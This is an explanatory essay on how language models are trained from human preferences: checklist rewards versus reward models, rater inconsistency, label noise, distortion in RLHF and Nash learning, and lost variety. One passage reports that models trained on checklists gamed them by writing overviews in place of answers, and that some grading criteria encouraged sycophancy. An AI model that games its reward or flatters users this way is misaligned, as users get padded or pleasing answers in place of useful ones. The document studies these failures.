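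None of these methods used a reward model trained on comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics are better than rankings. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared the two directly. For each of 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used answers of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored pairs of answers against the checklist, with help from small programs for items such as required keywords.

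They used the scores to choose the better answer in each pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they used two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the better answers instead.

| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
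| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B model without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| 72B model with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

(The Arena-Hard scores are adjusted for style and the AlpacaEval scores for length.)

Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer meets a list of stated requirements, while the Skywork reward model did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use more general requests. The paper's title therefore overstates the results. Checklists were more dependable, though, because they improved the model on all four benchmarks, while Skywork made it worse on FollowBench.

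This pattern makes sense if a checklist mainly captures what a request spells out. A comparison can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. That is useful if those qualities matter to the user, but harmful if they are only length or confidence.

Predicting preferences well also didn't guarantee good training. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, Skywork picked the preferred answer on 89.9% of the difficult chat questions, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. Preference tuning wasn't always better than imitation either. SFT on chatbot conversations raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's FollowBench score from 38.8 to 55.8, while DPO with checklists raised it to 51.7.

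Models can exploit checklists too. In early experiments, some learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added one item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and without padding. The wording of the criteria also matters. For example, the grading instructions for social harmony encouraged sycophancy. Checklists also require a lot of computation, since scoring all the answers would take about four days on eight high-end processors.

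More recent work tends to combine these signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that they complement automatic checks of correctness, and cites an experiment in which both together worked better than either alone. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use subject experts to guide the rubrics in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Developers also combine signals, as the accounts of GPT-4o's and Tülu 3's training showed.

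## Do rankings record stable preferences, and whose?

A summary that says the couple went swimming when they didn't is wrong, whatever the rater thinks of it. Many comparisons have no such standard. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, one reply might appeal to their faith and another might not. A rater who has to choose between them may have had no preference before being asked, and the next rater may firmly prefer the other reply.

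### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers met this problem long before RLHF. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a judgement, but the person forms it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so rewording the question can change it. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent.

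Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people talked with 21 language models, often about values, and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were.

Some people in PRISM scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. Their scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs, and in 44 of the 136 the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preferences, a person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54, perhaps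 because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers picked these cases because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how common each type is among all ratings.

No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent. Across three such pairs, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. This comparison tests knowledge as well as stability, since someone who knows nothing about reactors may not realise that the two requests match.

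### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to combine two comparisons. They simulated votes by panels of five drawn from all the raters, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. Their appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half. Together, these 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, whereas the 17 alone would be only 11%. The paper also reports a 13-point shift in average ratings, which is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

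Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who gives a harm rating of 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 95 to a request for methods would look inconsistent, although both ratings are sensible. Someone who gives 95 to everything on the theme would look very consistent, which may partly explain why the more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings.

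The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but it does not show that the excluded raters had no opinions. *PluriHarms* found that information about the individual rater predicted ratings better than the consensus did, which suggests that much of the disagreement was real.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and that the problem is worst for abstract or value-laden judgements. Judging two summaries against a short Reddit post is closer to the first case. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Developers can at least measure the problem by having people judge 5% to 8% of items twice. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

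### Choices that raters didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

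The raters noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it when people chose between photographs of faces. One rater had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in said Lucifer was a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

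This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the experiment left the recorded choices alone. A person can also choose for good reasons without remembering the text, especially once the other answer has disappeared from the screen. In 35% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, so some of the preference had survived. In 21% they fitted the swapped answer, and in most of the rest they were too vague to match either. Asking people to repeat the same comparison a week later would test stability more directly. It may be more worrying that Wu's participants agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

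### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some labels. The table shows how much accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell for a model with 86 million parameters.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy barely changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. The gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, or 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

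The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, and 30% of the labels are then reversed. A now wins

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

of the comparisons. The reward model still puts A first, so its accuracy is unaffected, but the gap in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.49. At the same β, RLHF will then do much less to favour A. A developer who checks only accuracy will miss this, although a lower β can make up for some of it.

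With half the labels reversed, the data contain no information about preferences. Using a reward model trained on these data to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking one at random, yet the chosen answer's score kept rising with the number of samples. The scores were partly related to answer length.

Errors on close comparisons did more damage than errors on clear ones. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real raters are probably least reliable on close comparisons, but an undecided rater picks at random, which produces fewer errors than reversing every label.

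*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could lead many raters to make the same error. Raters under prolonged stress might start to prefer immediate comfort to practical advice. Suppose 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and the stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. A 50–50 choice then becomes 53–47 in favor of the comforting answer, however many labels a developer collects. With β at 0.1, RLHF would raise that answer's share from 50% to 77%.

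So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data, and their evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation. They propose a pilot study on three versions of Tülu 3, but it would only test their measures of emotional style and couldn't show that the raters' state had caused any differences.

### Sixty people against forty

Rankings can also go wrong when everyone knows exactly what they want. Suppose people value two answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

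| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If each person always votes for their favourite, A wins 60 to 40, although B is much better on average because the majority would lose little by getting B, while the minority gets nothing from A. The votes don't show this because each one counts the same however much the voter cares.

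People who are less sure of their choices reveal more. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry formula and picks A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−b(value of A − value of B))

Here b measures how reliably a person picks the answer they value more, and is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. With b at 5, someone in the majority, who values the two answers almost equally, picks A only 62% of the time, while someone in the minority almost always picks B.

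| b | Majority's votes for A | Minority's votes for A | All votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

B wins as long as b is below about 16. Some inconsistency is therefore useful, but only when it reflects how much people care, since they waver most when the choice matters least to them. Random scores for a greeting don't show how much people care, and a change caused by the wording of a question can push the result in either direction.

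### How much value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this loss can get. They define a method's distortion as

best achievable average value / average value of the trained model

in the worst possible population, with unlimited comparisons. If a method picked A in the example, the ratio would be 0.94/0.6, or about 1.6.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With b at 5, every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50–50. No method can tell the special answer from the rest, even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

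(b/2) · (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

This is 1.08 when b is 1, 2.5 when b is 5, and about b/2 when b is large.

This analysis compares RLHF with a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a majority of head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. The table shows how distortion grows when b is large. DPO gives the same results as RLHF in this analysis.

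| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | b/2 | b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least b, at most in proportion to b² | At least exponential in b |

The Nash method thus matches the best possible guarantee in both settings. With a KL limit, RLHF has no upper bound for some ways of choosing which answers to compare.

RLHF can do so badly because one score per answer can't always fit every comparison. Here is a version of their argument with b at 5:

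| | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Response X beats response Y in 71% of comparisons. But Y beats a third response, Z, 3.6% of the time and X beats Z only 3.2%, because a few people like Y very much. If nearly all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model will score Y slightly above X. Suppose the reference model almost never writes Z, so training can't make it common within the KL limit. If RLHF then optimizes the reward hard enough, it will choose Y over X and give people less than a sixth of the value they could have had. The Nash method compares X with Y directly and chooses X.

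These results describe worst cases and didn't involve training a language model. They also assume that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. In the bad case for RLHF, the comparisons involve answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the reference model, which is closer to common practice. The Nash method doesn't fix the original example either, because it also chooses A if the majority always votes for A.

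### Context that the reward model can't see

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more general problem, which they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affected a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or how she understood the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

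Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that an ordinary reward model then ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives. This is essentially an old voting rule called the Borda count, and it doesn't recover what any particular person values. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. In the 60/40 example, an ideal estimate would show that people disagree sharply about A but all value B at 0.9 or more, and a cautious developer could choose B. The vote totals for a single pair can't provide this estimate, because an 80–20 result could mean that everyone mildly prefers one answer or that a minority strongly opposes it.

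Developers can also make some of the context visible. If an assistant is given a user's group, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority, and everyone gets a value of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash approach to overlapping groups. Its method needs only one comparison per person and matches the best possible guarantee for every listed group at the same time. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

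They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have been worth 8% more than what it got. With the ordinary Nash method, distortion averaged 1.28, or 28% more. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible essays. The method also can't help if the known groups are unrelated to people's tastes.

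### A liking for the familiar

Even when several answers are equally good, training on rankings may favour one of them. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries of the same post more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this kind of narrowing to raters who prefer familiar text. They suppose that the reward model learns

r(x, y) = true quality + α log q(y | x)

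where q is the reference model's probability and α measures the preference for familiar text. The exact solution for RLHF then becomes

p(y | x) ∝ q(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality/β)

Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is zero, RLHF does not change these probabilities. If α equals β, they become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, the most common joke's probability rises to 92%.

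To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset, choosing pairs in which raters had scored both answers as equally correct. Answers to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. These numbers can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* measured average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and raters have good reason to prefer clear writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

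Changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety. When the researchers asked the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and the new prompt recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Training had therefore made the less common answers harder to get but had not removed them.

Rankings aren't the only possible cause of reduced variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. But it also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that some model families lose most of their variety during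 SFT and others during DPO.

### Answers that nobody offers

Raters also have less to choose from when a model writes similar answers to the same prompt. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

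When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one answer that expressed traditional values. A religious rater would therefore usually have to rank four secular answers. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

To test how this affected training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM prompts that best fit a particular value, such as traditional values. They trained Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method. When the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models, the trained models expressed the chosen value hardly more than the originals. They won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals when trained on deliberately varied answers from just one model. GPT-4o was the judge in both training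 and testing, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real users. But SFT on the chosen answers and DPO both failed when the answers were too alike, so the problem was the narrow range of answers and not the training objective.

The researchers then built a dataset, Community Alignment, with varied answers. Its raters could also write their own prompts, and they explained 44% of their choices. The table compares the dataset with two older ones.

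| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |

Having many raters for one prompt shows how much people disagree about the same answers, and having many conversations per rater makes it easier to learn what one person likes. The varied answers may also partly explain why this dataset showed so little net preference for agreement with the user. Developers still have to decide whose preferences a model should follow when people disagree.

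### Demonstrations from many people

People who write their own answers aren't limited to what a model offers. A religious writer can mention faith in a message of condolence even if no model would have. SFT also keeps the variety in these answers better than a method that pushes towards the highest score, because it trains the model to match how often people give each answer.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this with answers to three large social surveys. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the rate for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a higher ratio means they vary less. For instance, if people split 60–40 between two answers, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If the model splits 90–10, two of its answers match 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.6.

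Three of the four models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough survey answers, all four came close to 1. On people's solutions to coding problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people, and SFT moved the ratios towards 1 whether they started above or below it. The experiments didn't include preference tuning on the same people's judgements, and survey answers are much shorter than stories or advice.

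Matching the population doesn't always serve it well, though. In the 60/40 example, if everyone writes down their favourite answer, a model trained perfectly with SFT gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, whoever is asking. The average value is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.74

That is better than always giving A but worse than always giving B. Nobody in the majority writes B, so the demonstrations don't show that they would have liked it almost as much as A. Comparisons would show this, because with b at 5, people in the majority would choose B 38% of the time, and B would get 62% of all votes.
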